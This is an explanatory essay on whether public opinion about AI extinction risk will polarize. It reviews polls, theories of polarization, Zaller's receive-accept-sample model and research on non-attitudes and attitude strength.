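# Are public attitudes to AI extinction risk too new and weakly held to polarize?

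## What the question asks and what polarization means

AI extinction risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence will wipe out humanity. The argument for taking it seriously doesn't assume that AI would hate people. Brigitte Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, quotes Stephen Hawking's 2017 argument that a very intelligent system will be extremely good at reaching its goals, and that if those goals differ from human ones, people are in trouble. People who work on AI disagree about the risk. Whether the general public will also divide over it, and along what lines, depends on how opinions form, which political scientists and psychologists have studied for decades on other issues.

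For most of its history the idea that AI could cause human extinction had a small audience. Nerlich searched a news database for articles that mentioned AI together with existential risk. The earliest British one dated from 2007, and by June 2023 she could find only about 200. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, greatly widened the discussion by publishing a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a "global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories listed in the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won computing's Turing Award, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Nobody from Meta's leadership had signed. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organizers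 wrote in a preamble that they wanted to "open up discussion".

In April 2023, before the CAIS statement came out, the polling company YouGov asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and 46% said very or somewhat concerned. A few days after the statement's release, Jamie Elsey and David Moss of the research organization Rethink Priorities ran a poll on its exact wording. In *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* (2023), they estimated that 59% of US adults agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed, but that 68% worried about AI's harms only a little or not at all in daily life.

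That combination is why the effect of debate on opinion matters. If hearing both sides drives people apart, every televised debate and careful two-sided article does some harm, because it leaves the public less able to agree on a response. If opinions are too weakly held for that, the harm disappears, but so may most of the benefit, since people persuaded one week may change back the next. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people before and after an evening at Harvard where Soares argued that AI could kill everyone and Kestin put counterarguments to him. Of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. These people had chosen to attend a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they answered the second survey right after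 the event, so it is hard to know whether the new estimates lasted.

### Kinds of polarization

*The evolving study of political polarization* (Erdogan, Jaworsky and colleagues, 2026) describes nearly a dozen kinds of polarization, several of which overlap. For AI extinction risk, it helps to distinguish a few narrower terms.

Attitude polarization happens when people who start on opposite sides see the same information and end up further apart. Partisan sorting happens when supporters of different parties come to hold different views on an issue, on average, for whatever reason. In a parallel shift, groups that start in different places move in the same direction by similar amounts, so the gap between them stays about the same. Affective polarization, by contrast, is dislike between parties, which can grow even if nobody's view of any issue changes.

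To illustrate the differences, suppose two parties, Blue and Green, have 1,000 supporters each. At the start, 45% of Blue supporters and 42% of Green supporters are concerned that AI could cause human extinction, a total of 870 people out of 2,000.

| What happens | Blue concerned | Green concerned | Gap | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 45% | 42% | 3 points | 43.5% |
| Parallel shift | 50% | 47% | 3 points | 48.5% |
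| The same shift ten days later | 47% | 44% | 3 points | 45.5% |
| Attitude polarization | 55% | 32% | 23 points | 43.5% |
| Partisan sorting | 55% | 32% | 23 points | 43.5% |
| Growing dislike only | 45% | 42% | 3 points | 43.5% |

In the parallel shift, both groups read the same alarming article and concern rises by five points in each. The political scientist Alexander Coppock argues in *Persuasion in Parallel* (2021) that people normally respond to arguments this way, and five points is about the effect he expects from an opinion piece or a video. He also finds that only a third to a half of the effect remains after ten days, and the third row is based on that finding.

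In the attitude polarization row, both groups watch the same debate. Blue supporters lean slightly toward worry, so they remember the arguments for it and look for flaws in the arguments against it. Green supporters do the reverse. Concern then rises among Blue supporters and falls among Green supporters. Lord, Ross and Lepper claimed to have found this pattern in a famous 1979 experiment, but Coppock thinks it almost never happens.

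The party percentages are a poor way to detect attitude polarization, which concerns people who start with opposed views. The parties barely differ, with Blue at 45% and Green at 42%, and each has many worried and unworried supporters. If the debate made the worried people more worried and the unworried people more dismissive, that would be a clear case of attitude polarization, but the table would still show 45% and 42%. To detect it, a researcher has to group people by their starting opinion and measure how strongly they feel.

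Partisan sorting can produce the same 55% and 32% in different ways. In one, Blue politicians start warning about AI and Green politicians start mocking the warnings. A hundred unconcerned Blue supporters then follow their leaders and become concerned, while a hundred concerned Green supporters follow theirs and stop being concerned. In another, nobody changes their mind about AI, but a hundred concerned Green supporters swap parties with a hundred unconcerned Blue ones. Morris Fiorina, in *The Political Parties Have Sorted* (2016), notes that sorting can also happen as older voters die and younger ones with more consistent views replace them. He reads the American evidence as showing that people more often change their opinions to fit their party than the other way round, although one study of abortion found the opposite.

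Abortion is also his best example of how far sorting can go without any change in the country as a whole. Since the 1970s a large national survey has asked Americans whether abortion should be legal in each of six circumstances, and the average number of yes answers has stayed at about four for forty years. Activists at the parties' conventions had begun to diverge even before the Supreme Court's 1973 decision in Roe v. Wade. Ordinary Democrats and Republicans took nearly two decades to follow, and they have kept separating since 1992. Fiorina uses the word "polarization" only for a shrinking middle, which he calls "logically independent" of sorting. In the Blue and Green example, polarization would mean that people with mild or no opinions about AI became rare in both parties.

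In the last row, every opinion about AI stays the same, but Blue supporters' average rating of the Green party, on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), falls from 40 to 20. American election surveys have used this "feeling thermometer" for decades, and ratings of the opposing party have fallen steadily since the late 1980s. Fiorina (2024), in *What About Affective Polarization?*, doubts that low ratings are a sign of hatred. He cites a survey in which 18% of Red Sox fans said they would be upset if their child married a Yankees fan, close to the 19% of Republicans who said so about a Democrat, though 32% of Democrats said so about a Republican. He also thinks that low ratings partly reflect disagreement on policy, so the measure is not as separate from issues as some researchers suppose.

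Disagreement over an issue and hostility between camps can feed each other. *Polarization is the psychological foundation of collective engagement* (Smith, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) gives COVID-19 as a case where disagreement over a new problem split people into camps, which then became hostile. But on AI each needs its own measure, because a feeling thermometer would not show whether Americans disagree about extinction risk, and they could differ in concern without resenting each other for it.

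### Strong opinions and new issues

Psychologists call an attitude strong when it lasts, resists attempts to change it, and affects how a person thinks and acts. An extreme answer can reflect a weak attitude, as when someone tells a pollster that AI will very probably kill everyone and gives a different number next month. People with strong attitudes tend to be more certain, know more about the issue and consider it more important, but each of these can vary separately. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain 2026) reports that in a poll from the early summer of 2026, 27% of voters thought AI extinction was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues.

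Answers that change with the form of the question can also be a sign of a weak attitude. In an earlier survey, Rethink Priorities offered verbal options, and an estimated 66% of Americans would have called extinction from AI "not at all likely". When Elsey and Moss asked for a percentage in June 2023, half the population put the chance above 15%, and only 13% put it at zero. Opinion could have changed that much in a few months, but it's much more likely that many people had no number in mind until they were asked for one.

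Weak attitudes are usually expected to be easier to change. That is a reasonable starting point, but the review *Attitude Strength* (2023) includes the assumption that nearly all persuasion works better on weaker attitudes among the ideas researchers have had to revise since the 1990s.

An issue's novelty is how recently it came to public notice, whereas strength is a property of a person's opinion about it. Opinions on new issues are often weak because people need time to think, argue and commit themselves, but people can also hold strong opinions on a new issue or weak opinions on an old one. Elsey and Moss described AI risk in 2023 as "only just surfacing" in public discussion.

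Israelis quickly took firm sides on a new issue after their government introduced its judicial reform plan in January 2023. Simunovic, Dorfman and Katzir (2024), in *Exploring motivated reasoning in polarization over the unfolding 2023 judicial reform*, found that supporters and opponents differed in patriotism, national identity and whether they trusted the government or the courts. Hardly anyone can have had a long-considered opinion about the plan itself, but people had long-standing feelings about the institutions involved, and opinions based on those feelings should be about as durable as the feelings are.

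The flat tax is a contrasting case because Americans have argued for decades about whether everyone should pay the same income tax rate. Coppock and two colleagues had some people read a 1,000-word newspaper article by Senator Rand Paul supporting a flat tax, then asked them and a group who had read nothing for their view on a seven-point scale. Among participants from an online labor market, the article moved Republicans 1.13 points toward a flat tax and Democrats 0.54 points. Policy professionals moved about half as much. That one article had these effects suggests that many people's opinions on this old question were not very firm.

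Coppock counts this as persuasion in parallel because both parties moved in the same direction, though that is a generous use of "parallel". Republicans moved twice as far as Democrats and already liked the flat tax more, so the article widened the gap between the parties by more than half a point. A party gap can therefore grow a little without anyone resisting the argument, and a small increase in the party gap on AI would not by itself show resistance.

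### Three views and how to tell them apart

Theories of public opinion suggest three answers to whether attitudes to AI extinction risk will polarize. The message view is that most people have no settled opinion on the risk, so they drift toward the last argument they heard and no lasting division forms. The party-cue view is that parties can easily organize weakly held opinions, so the public will split once politicians take recognizable sides and voters notice. The values view is that people judge a new danger by what they already care about, such as individual freedom or the good of the community, so they divide over it before any party leader speaks. The first two views draw heavily on the work of the political scientist John Zaller, who argued that people answer survey questions from whatever reasons are on their minds at the time.

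Researchers could distinguish these views fairly clearly by asking the same people the same question a few weeks apart. If the message view is right, many people will change their answers, even where the national average barely moves. If people's values have already determined their opinions, most should answer the same way both times.

Experiments can separate the effect of an argument from that of a party cue, meaning information about where a party stands. Coppock insists on this distinction, and he accepts that cues can push partisans apart, which arguments rarely do. Telling people that Republicans in Congress support a bill usually raises support among Republicans and lowers it among Democrats. The party-cue view is therefore compatible with all his findings about arguments. On that view, an argument about AI extinction risk should move Blue and Green supporters alike if no politician's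 name is attached, and drive them apart if one is. On the values view, the argument alone should divide people if it touches something on which their values differ.

Fiorina finds that in American party sorting, politicians and activists move first and the attentive public follows, with the clearest division among the people most involved in politics. If attitudes to AI risk follow this pattern, a party gap should open after prominent politicians have taken positions, and it should be widest among people who follow the news closely. A gap that existed while both parties' leaders were silent or took mixed positions would favor the values view.

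We can learn very little from a party gap in a single poll. When YouGov asked whether any technology might end humanity, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned, and all three views could explain that gap. Supporters of the two parties differ in their values, hear different politicians and read different news, so the latest message to reach a Democrat may differ from the latest to reach a Republican. A better test is to compare Democrats and Republicans who share values. If the gap between them mostly vanishes, differences in values probably caused it, and if it remains, party is the likelier cause.

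The views can also be right at different times, since people may drift at first and divide later. If concern rose in every group at once and was still higher a year later, that would not fit any of the three well.

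## How Zaller's receive-accept-sample model works

The message view and the party-cue view both come from *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*, in which Zaller (1992) tried to explain how Americans turn what politicians, journalists and experts say into the answers they give pollsters. In his receive-accept-sample (RAS) model, people receive some of the messages in circulation, accept some of those, and answer pollsters from a sample of what they have accepted. Most of the model's parts were already ten or more years old. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) called the book "mainly an organizational achievement" because it joined up ideas from groups of researchers who rarely communicated.

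### Answers without fixed opinions

Survey researchers had long known that people often give different answers when asked the same question again. In January and June 1980, interviewers asked the same Americans the same questions about relations with Russia and about government services. Only 45% to 55% gave the same answer both times, and about 30% would have done so by chance. Philip Converse had argued in 1964 that many such people had no real opinion (a "non-attitude") and chose an answer almost at random to be polite. Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that people's opinions were stable but vague questions measured them badly.

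Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, thought people's survey answers change because most people have reasons on both sides of most issues. They describe a teacher who told an interviewer in May 1987 that the government must spend more, because the schools were in crisis. A month later the teacher wanted spending cuts, because government had grown too big, and didn't mention the schools. The teacher needn't have changed their mind, since a different reason may have come up first in the second interview.

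Zaller and Feldman call this kind of reason a consideration. One person's considerations about AI might include a scientist's warning, a film about killer robots, a chatbot's silly mistake, and a feeling that predictions of doom never come true. When they are asked whether AI could end humanity, their answer will depend on which of these comes to mind.

Zaller and Feldman used a 1987 survey to measure how common mixed reasons are. Interviewers asked 457 people about job guarantees, government services and aid to Black Americans, and spoke to 360 of them again a month later. Some people answered each question and then said what had gone through their minds. Others had to discuss the ideas in the question before answering. Depending on the issue, 36% to 48% of the first group showed some ambivalence, compared with about 75% of the second. The second group also got more prompts, which gave them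 more chances to contradict themselves. But even in the first group, ambivalence was common on issues that were far from new.

### The four axioms and a first example

Zaller's book reduces the model to four axioms. In the wording that a university handout, *John Zaller's RAS Model*, takes from the book, they come to this:

- Reception: the more a person engages with an issue, the more likely they are to come across political messages about it and understand them.
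- Resistance: "People tend to resist arguments that are inconsistent with their political predispositions", but only so far as they know enough to see the inconsistency.
- Accessibility: the more recently a person has thought about a consideration, the less time it takes to come to mind.
- Response: people answer survey questions by averaging across the considerations that are accessible at that moment.

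Someone who rarely thinks about an issue may have only one consideration accessible, and then there is nothing to average. For such a person the chance of a worried answer about AI is

W / (W + U)

where W is the number of considerations in their mind that favor worry and U is the number that don't. Zaller uses L and C, for liberal and conservative considerations.

Suppose two people hear and accept the same new warning about AI. One has hardly thought about the subject and has two considerations, one on each side. The other has followed it for years and has forty, twenty on each side. Before the warning, each had an even chance of giving a worried answer. Afterwards the newcomer's chance is 2/3, a rise of 17 points, and the other person's is 21/41, a rise of about one point. If the newcomer accepts a reassuring message the following week, their chance returns to even, at 2/4.

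This is the drift that the message view describes, and the accessibility axiom makes it larger for a while. A warning heard this morning is more likely to come to mind than one heard last year, so for a few days the newcomer's chance of a worried answer is above 2/3. As the memory fades, the chance falls back toward 2/3. It falls to 1/2 only if the person forgets the warning or hears something on the other side.

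A stable opinion needs a large store of considerations, most of them on the same side. A person with forty considerations, twenty on each side, who answers from whichever comes to mind first is equally likely to give either answer, so their answers in two interviews would match only half the time. If 36 of the forty favored worry, the chance of a worried answer would be 90%, and two answers would match 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). This requirement helps define "crystallization", a word Zaller and Feldman thought earlier researchers had used as a metaphor without explaining how to recognize it.

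In *Basic processes of "attitude change"* (1992), a chapter of the book, Zaller writes that attitudes in the usual sense "do not exist" in his model. Persuasion happens when people add to the considerations they have stored, which permanently changes how likely they are to answer one way or the other. A single answer isn't enough to tell whether this has happened. When people give a higher estimate of AI risk right after a talk, as in the Harvard survey, the increase may come partly from new considerations, which last, and partly from the talk being fresh in their minds.

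### Who moves after a message

In the first example both people heard the warning and accepted it. Often people do neither. Zaller treats the chance that a message changes someone as a product:

P(change) = P(receive) × P(accept, if received)

He models each part with a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1. Leaving out some details, the two functions are

P(receive) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a₀ + a₁ × awareness))

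P(accept, if received) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁ × awareness + b₂ × predisposition))

Awareness is how much a person follows and understands politics, which Zaller prefers to measure with factual quiz questions. Predisposition is how far a person's party, ideology or values favor the message. The constant a₀ is higher for a message that the news repeats day after day. The coefficient a₁ is positive because more aware people hear more messages. b₂ is also positive, but b₁ is negative because more aware people are better at spotting a message that conflicts with their outlook.

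Because the acceptance curve flattens near the top, awareness has little effect on whether people who already favor a message accept it. If greater awareness lowers the sum inside the acceptance function by one, a friendly listener's sum might fall from 4 to 3, and the chance of acceptance from 98% to 95%. An unfriendly listener's sum might fall from 1 to 0, and the chance of acceptance from 73% to 50%.

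Awareness therefore works in two directions on people whom a message doesn't suit. It makes them more likely to hear the message and less likely to accept it. Here is an invented example of an unwelcome message:

| Awareness | Receives it | Accepts it, if received | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Middle | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| High | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.095 |

The least aware people would mostly accept the message, but four out of five never hear it. Nearly all of the most aware people hear it, but nine out of ten who hear it reject it. Moderately aware people change their opinions most, because they hear a fair amount and don't know enough to reject all of it.

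The people in the middle don't always move most. If the message were so loud that it reached 70%, 95% and 99% of the three groups, and acceptance stayed the same, the chances of change would be 0.56, 0.475 and 0.099, and the least aware would move most. If it were so faint that it reached only 1%, 5% and 50%, the chances would be 0.008, 0.025 and 0.05, and the most aware would move most. In another chapter, *Tests of the one-message model* (1992), Zaller treats loudness and the familiarity of the issue as the two features of a message that decide which pattern appears. Familiarity matters because well-informed people have many considerations about an old issue, which a new message has to overcome, and far fewer about a new one. So the low acceptance rate of the most aware in the table would suit a long-running argument about taxes better than the first months of news about AI extinction.

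### Why resistance needs a cue

Under Zaller's resistance axiom, people with strong political values can still accept an argument that conflicts with those values if they don't notice the conflict, and he thinks they often need help to notice it. Dobrzynska and Blais (2005), in *The RAS Model*, quote his statement that the necessary information "is carried in cueing messages". These messages are separate from the argument itself and tell people which party, movement or set of values the argument belongs to.

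Suppose a Green party supporter who dislikes regulation reads that the makers of powerful AI systems should have to prove them safe before release. The argument mentions a scientist and an accident, but no politicians. If that is all the reader knows, they may well accept the argument. If they have also heard a Green senator call the proposal a Blue plan to control the technology industry, they have a reason to reject it before considering the scientist or the accident. A Green supporter with the same values who doesn't follow the news will probably never hear the senator.

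Supporters of the party-cue view and the values view disagree about this axiom. Values count as predispositions in Zaller's model, so he agrees that they determine what people accept. But he doubts that most people can see for themselves how their values apply to a new issue. Supporters of the values view think many can, at least when the issue involves something as basic as freedom or physical danger.

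In Zaller's model, people who reject an argument keep the attitude they had, so hearing a warning doesn't make anyone less worried. A single message can still open a gap between two groups if only one accepts it, but the groups move in opposite directions only if there are messages on both sides. For example, if everyone at a debate hears both cases and keeps only the considerations that suit their outlook, their attitudes end up further apart. Attitudes can therefore polarize without anyone reacting against an argument.

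### When leaders agree and when they divide

Zaller derives two patterns of public opinion from these rules. By elites he means the politicians, officials, journalists, experts and activists who supply most political information. In what he calls the mainstream pattern, elites across the political spectrum agree, so people hear arguments for one position and no cue against it. Because they have no basis for resisting the message, awareness affects only whether they hear it, and support rises with awareness in every political camp.

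Suppose Blue and Green leaders both warn about AI, and everyone who hears the warning has a 0.8 probability of accepting it. With the reception rates in the table above, 16% of the least aware people in each party gain a worried consideration, compared with 48% of the moderately aware and 76% of the most aware. Blue and Green supporters both become more worried, and the most aware people in each party are the most worried.

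In the polarization pattern, elites divide. Blue leaders now warn that AI could cause human extinction and Green leaders say the danger is hype, and the two messages are equally loud. Everyone who hears their own side's message accepts it with a probability of 0.8. They accept the other side's with a probability of 0.8 if they have low awareness, 0.5 if they are in the middle and 0.1 if they have high awareness. Among 1,000 moderately aware Blue supporters, 480 accept the warning and 300 accept the reassurance, so 61.5% of the new considerations favor worry. Working this out for every group gives the following:

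| Awareness | New considerations favoring worry, Blue | The same, Green | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 50% | none |
| Middle | 61.5% | 38.5% | 23 points |
| High | 89% | 11% | 78 points |

The gap between partisans widens with political awareness, so well-informed people are the most likely to polarize. Hearing about the dispute doesn't moderate their views, because they learn the arguments and which side makes each one from the same news reports.

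In this example, 16% of low-awareness people in each party accept the warning and 16% accept the reassurance. Many of them will answer differently next month, but their average won't change. So drift and polarization can happen in the same country at the same time, among different people. How much of each a pollster finds will depend on how many people have heard the cues, and a new issue can go from mostly drift to mostly polarization without anyone hearing a better argument.

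### Nixon, Vietnam and the evidence for the patterns

In the late summer of 1971, President Nixon announced on television that he was imposing wage and price controls, sharply reversing his administration's policy. Commentators across the political spectrum approved. In *The mainstream and polarization effects* (1992), a chapter of his book, Zaller uses two sets of polls that happened to capture the effect on public opinion. Support for controls among Republican activists rose from 37% to 82% almost overnight. Democratic activists barely moved, because most already favored controls. The general public became about ten points more favorable over the following weeks. Republican activists follow politics closely and had principled reasons to object, but they heard no objections from people they trusted.

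The Vietnam War is Zaller's most important case because it includes both patterns. In 1964 leaders of both parties supported American involvement, and the Senate voted 88 to 2 for the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution, which authorized military force. Zaller found that better-informed people, including liberals, were more likely to support the war. Opposition then grew among liberal leaders, and by the end of the decade well-informed liberals and conservatives held very different views of the war.

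Zaller's main evidence that cues produced that change comes from 1964 to 1966, when moderately informed liberals became more supportive of the war while highly informed liberals turned against it. He attributes the split to the relative loudness of the two messages. The case for the war was everywhere and reached people who followed the news only casually. The antiwar case was still faint and reached only the most attentive liberals, who could also tell that it came from their own side. If liberals and conservatives had instead thought about the war for six years and reached different conclusions in line with their values, it's hard to see why liberals would have moved in opposite directions according to how closely they followed the news.

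The crossover is good but limited evidence. Zaller applied the full model, with two opposing messages, only to Vietnam, though he also found crossovers in congressional elections and the 1984 Democratic primaries. The political scientist Larry Bartels objected that Zaller had put the wrong variables into his statistical models of Vietnam and the congressional elections. Zaller agreed that the variables were stand-ins, but replied that the crossovers are visible in the raw data. He also wished someone would directly measure the cues people had received.

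Other evidence shows the party gap widening with awareness but doesn't show why. In graphs that Michael Tesler made for Zaller, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call the budget deficit very important in December 2007, under George W. Bush, but Republicans were more likely to do so in December 2011, under Barack Obama. The two surveys offered different response options, so their percentages aren't comparable, but in both the gap was largest among well-informed people. If the gap came from a long-held belief in balanced budgets, it shouldn't have reversed when the other party won the presidency.

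Cindy Kam, one of the scholars Zaller responded to in 2012, had cited psychological evidence that people who care about a subject can come up with their own arguments against a message. Zaller agreed that some do, but he thought this was unlikely to be common because of the way opinions cluster. Among the best-informed quarter of voters in a 2008 survey, 84% of those who wanted higher taxes on the rich also wanted few or no limits on abortion, compared with 27% of other voters. A view on tax rates doesn't imply a view on abortion. Some deeper value could connect the two, but a simpler explanation would be that people trust the same politicians on both.

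### Objections from running tallies, Canada and persuasion experiments

One objection to Zaller's model, based on a 1986 argument by Reid Hastie and Bernadette Park, is that people often form a judgment as information arrives, then keep the judgment and forget the information. Milton Lodge and his colleagues took a similar view of how voters judge candidates. On this "online" account, a person keeps a running tally, so someone who can give no reason for worrying about AI may still have a solid opinion based on dozens of reports they no longer remember. Their answers would be steadier than the number of considerations they can recall would suggest.

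Zaller and Feldman replied with their 1987 survey. If people were reporting stored judgments, their thoughts needn't match their answers, but the two matched fairly closely. Remarks people made before answering had a correlation of about 0.40 with the answer, where 1 is a perfect match, and remarks made just afterwards had a correlation of about 0.70. The 0.40 figure is more useful, because people who have just answered may offer reasons to justify what they said. Zaller and Feldman admit that neither correlation shows that the thoughts caused the answers. People also need a reason to keep a tally. Voters know they will have to choose between candidates, but someone who saw a headline about AI in 2023 had no particular reason to start a tally on human extinction.

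Other critics blame the survey questions. Achen's successors found that less-informed people's opinions look much more coherent when researchers allow for error in the questions. Paul Goren found that poorly informed Americans connected their general values to specific policies about as well as the well-informed did. That would be a problem for the resistance axiom, which makes this connection depend on information. Zaller objected that Goren had removed all the randomness in people's answers, including the part due to ambivalence, which the model is meant to explain. When he reran two of Goren's tests, the link between values and policies was about 60% stronger among the best-informed third than among the worst-informed third. Still, Zaller conceded that information matters less for connecting closely related ideas, such as individualism and opposition to food stamps, than for connecting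 abortion with taxes.

Dobrzynska and Blais tested the model on the Canadian election of 1988, which the parties fought mainly over a proposed free trade agreement with the United States. The election study questioned 3,609 voters, about 80 a day for 47 days. Among the most politically aware third, 65% knew where the parties stood on ties with the United States, against 30% of the least aware third, as the reception axiom implies. But among people who knew the parties' positions, the more aware were no better at matching their opinions to their predispositions. Among voters predisposed against the agreement, the estimated chance of supporting it fell during the campaign by 0.66 for the least aware and by 0.55 for the most aware.

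The study's design makes this result weaker evidence against Zaller's model than it looks. The cue is knowing where the parties stand, and Dobrzynska and Blais had left out everyone who didn't know, so even the least aware people in the second test had what they needed to resist. Their result suggests that awareness matters mainly because it brings people the cue, and that in a campaign this intense, people who pay little attention to politics can use a cue as well as anybody else.

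Their other complaint is harder to answer. The model's predictions depend on how loud and how familiar a message is, and there is no agreed way to measure either, so a researcher can always decide afterwards that the message must have been of the right kind. Zaller more or less concedes this for data from a single moment. In the autumn of 2002, for example, even some of the best-informed Republicans resisted President Bush's case for invading Iraq. The model can fit that pattern and many others like it, but Zaller writes that in such cases it "isn't doing any real explanation". He would put more weight on tests that follow opinion over time or compare people who heard different messages. Researchers studying attitudes to AI should therefore say which cues are in circulation, and how widely people have heard them, before they look at the polls.

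Experiments on persuasion raise doubts about the resistance axiom. Coppock (2016), in *Positive, Small, Homogeneous, and Durable*, reports 20 survey experiments in which people moved toward the information they were given, whatever their ideology or initial beliefs. Zaller could reply that arguments in experiments often come without a cue, so nothing prompts people to resist. This reply is weaker for the flat-tax article, which was written by a Republican senator and still moved Democrats, though less than Republicans. The smaller movement fits the axiom if a cue makes acceptance less likely. But the Democrats' movement means that people only partly resist one article, even one by a well-known opponent, and the near-total rejection among the most aware people in the invented examples may be too strong.

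Enns (2007), in *The Uniform Nature of Mass Opinion*, also questions the role of awareness. In his rival theory, opinions depend on the proportion of messages people hear on each side, not the number. Someone who hears thirty warnings and ten reassurances should end up with a similar opinion to someone who hears three warnings and one reassurance, because the ratio is the same. On this theory, well-informed people have no special tendency to divide.

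### Influence from the public to its leaders

In his 1992 book, Zaller wrote mostly about how leaders influence the public. In 2012 he stood by the core of the model but thought he had overstated leaders' influence, because they choose their messages with the public in mind.

Zaller again uses Vietnam as his example, presenting evidence that Presidents Kennedy and Johnson both expected the war to go badly. In 1963 Kennedy told a journalist that voters would not re-elect him if he let the Communists take Vietnam, though polls did not show that voters were firmly committed to defending it. Kennedy was responding to what Zaller, borrowing a term from V. O. Key, calls latent opinion, meaning the opinion people will hold later, once events have unfolded and the other party has attacked. So the support for the war that the model explains well began partly with politicians' guesses about voters.

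If politicians mostly send the cues they expect to work, studies of those cues will overestimate how easily politicians can lead the public. Zaller doesn't think this damages the model, because Johnson's speeches may still have won over people who would otherwise have opposed the war. But it complicates the timing test for AI. If Blue politicians began warning about extinction because their own voters were more easily alarmed than Green voters, a party gap that opened afterwards would look like the effect of a cue even though it came partly from the voters' values.

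Latent opinion is also a reason to distrust polls about dangers people have never faced. In 1988, only 18% of Americans said the United States should send troops to defend Saudi Arabia if Iran attacked it. In 1990, Iraq invaded neighboring Kuwait and threatened Saudi Arabia, and more than 75% supported sending troops. Zaller doesn't blame the 1988 respondents, who had no way to know how they would feel. Questions about AI extinction have the same weakness, and today's answers could be a poor guide to opinion after a serious accident.

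People also do not always adopt their party's opinions. Between 1982 and 1997, the correlation between Americans' party and their view of abortion rose from 0.07 to 0.22, and among the best informed it rose from 0.04 to 0.36. This resembles the polarization pattern, but Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels concluded that well-informed people who cared about abortion had changed their party more often than their view. Zaller's model treats party as a predisposition that people bring to an issue, but here their views on the issue were strong enough to change their party.

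Zaller withdrew one part of the book almost entirely, including a parable about an imaginary country, Purple Land, where experts with different values debate new problems and citizens follow the experts who share their outlook. He now thinks activists and interest groups usually start partisan conflicts by working their way into a party and getting it to adopt their cause. If he is right, disagreement among AI researchers wouldn't be enough to divide the public by party.

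Zaller also changed his mind about what a large response to a leader means. In 1992 he presented Nixon's price controls as proof of a president's power. In 2012 he thought the rise in the activists' support from 37% to 82% was more a sign of how weakly they had held their opinion. He drew the same conclusion from experiments in which party labels have large effects, the main evidence for the party-cue view. Gabriel Lenz had found that voters who adopted their party's position during a campaign gave it little weight when they voted. So a wide party gap on AI in polls could have little effect on what people do. Zaller left open how firmly people keep the messages they accept, and for how long.

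## The view that weakly held opinions follow the latest message

Zaller left open how long people keep the messages they accept, and the message view depends on the answer. Its supporters think most people keep very little about a new issue. The argument has four steps:

1. Most people have only a handful of considerations about AI extinction, so one new argument counts for a lot.
2. They have heard few party cues that would prompt them to resist it.
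3. They have made no commitment to either answer. They haven't voted on it, joined a group over it or defended it to a friend.
4. A contrary argument therefore threatens nothing they want to keep, and they accept it about as readily as they accepted the one before.

If this view is right, opposing camps can't form, because people don't keep the same opinion for long enough. The least secure step in the argument is the shortage of political cues, since a few speeches could change that. The other steps rest on how little most people have thought about the subject.

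### Converse's non-attitudes

Converse's 1964 essay provides the classic evidence that many survey answers don't reflect firm opinions. Interviewers asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side two years later, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. Converse estimated that 18 in 20 members of Congress would do so.

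Converse was struck more by the pattern across all three interviews. People's answers in 1956 predicted their answers in 1960 about as well as their answers in 1958 did. Gradual changes of mind would have weakened the correlation over the longer gap. If the correlation between answers two years apart were 0.3 and people kept changing at the same rate, the correlation over four years would be about 0.09 (0.3 × 0.3).

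His explanation was that the public contains two groups. One has firm opinions and always gives the same answer. The other has non-attitudes and answers as if tossing a coin, so a longer wait makes its answers no more random than they already were. If a share s of the public has firm opinions, the share who take the same side twice is

s + (1 − s) / 2

If 13 in 20 answers matched, the model implies that about 30% of people had an opinion and 70% were guessing. It almost perfectly fitted one question, whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electric power. Converse thought fewer than 20% of voters had a real opinion on that question. The model fitted other questions less well, and he supposed that a small third group was really changing its mind.

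Achen's rival explanation, that the questions were vague, also fits the three-interview pattern, because a question that adds the same amount of random error to answers each time would produce equal correlations over two-year and four-year gaps. Converse partly answered this by picking out people who had raised an issue themselves elsewhere in the interview. Their answers to the standard question on that issue were much steadier. So the questions worked for people who cared about the issue, though people who know a subject may also find a vague question about it easier to interpret.

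Interviews can also produce opinions. Howe and Krosnick, in *The Psychology of Public Opinion*, describe an experiment about a proposed environmental clean-up. More people admitted to having no opinion when they could write their answer and put it in a sealed box than when they had to tell the interviewer. Polls on AI extinction probably also record opinions from some people who don't have one. Howe and Krosnick also report that people interviewed twice on a topic are less likely to say "no opinion" the second time, apparently because the first interview got them thinking. Questioning the same people repeatedly to measure drift may therefore firm up the opinions being measured.

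### What makes an attitude durable

Converse's model allows only for firm opinions and random answers. The psychologists Jon Krosnick and Richard Petty treated strength as a matter of degree, and looked for properties associated with attitudes that last and resist change. Miller and Peterson quote their 1995 list, which has four categories. The first covers properties of the attitude itself, such as how extreme it is. The second covers what a person has in memory, including how much they know and how quickly the attitude comes to mind (its accessibility). The third covers the person's beliefs about the attitude, such as how important it is to them and how certain they are of it. The fourth covers how the attitude formed, especially how much the person thought about the arguments, which psychologists call elaboration.

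These properties tend to occur together, so it is hard to know which ones matter. Conner, Wilding and Norman (2022), in *Testing predictors of attitude strength as determinants of attitude stability*, measured eight of them in 477 British adults. They asked about COVID-19 precautions such as face coverings and social distancing from December 2020, and again a month later. Attitudes were more stable when people considered the precaution important, felt certain, thought they knew the reasons for it or saw it as a moral matter. They were less stable when people's thoughts and feelings about it conflicted. With all eight in the same analysis, importance was the strongest predictor of stability. It was also the strongest predictor of whether people's behavior matched their attitudes.

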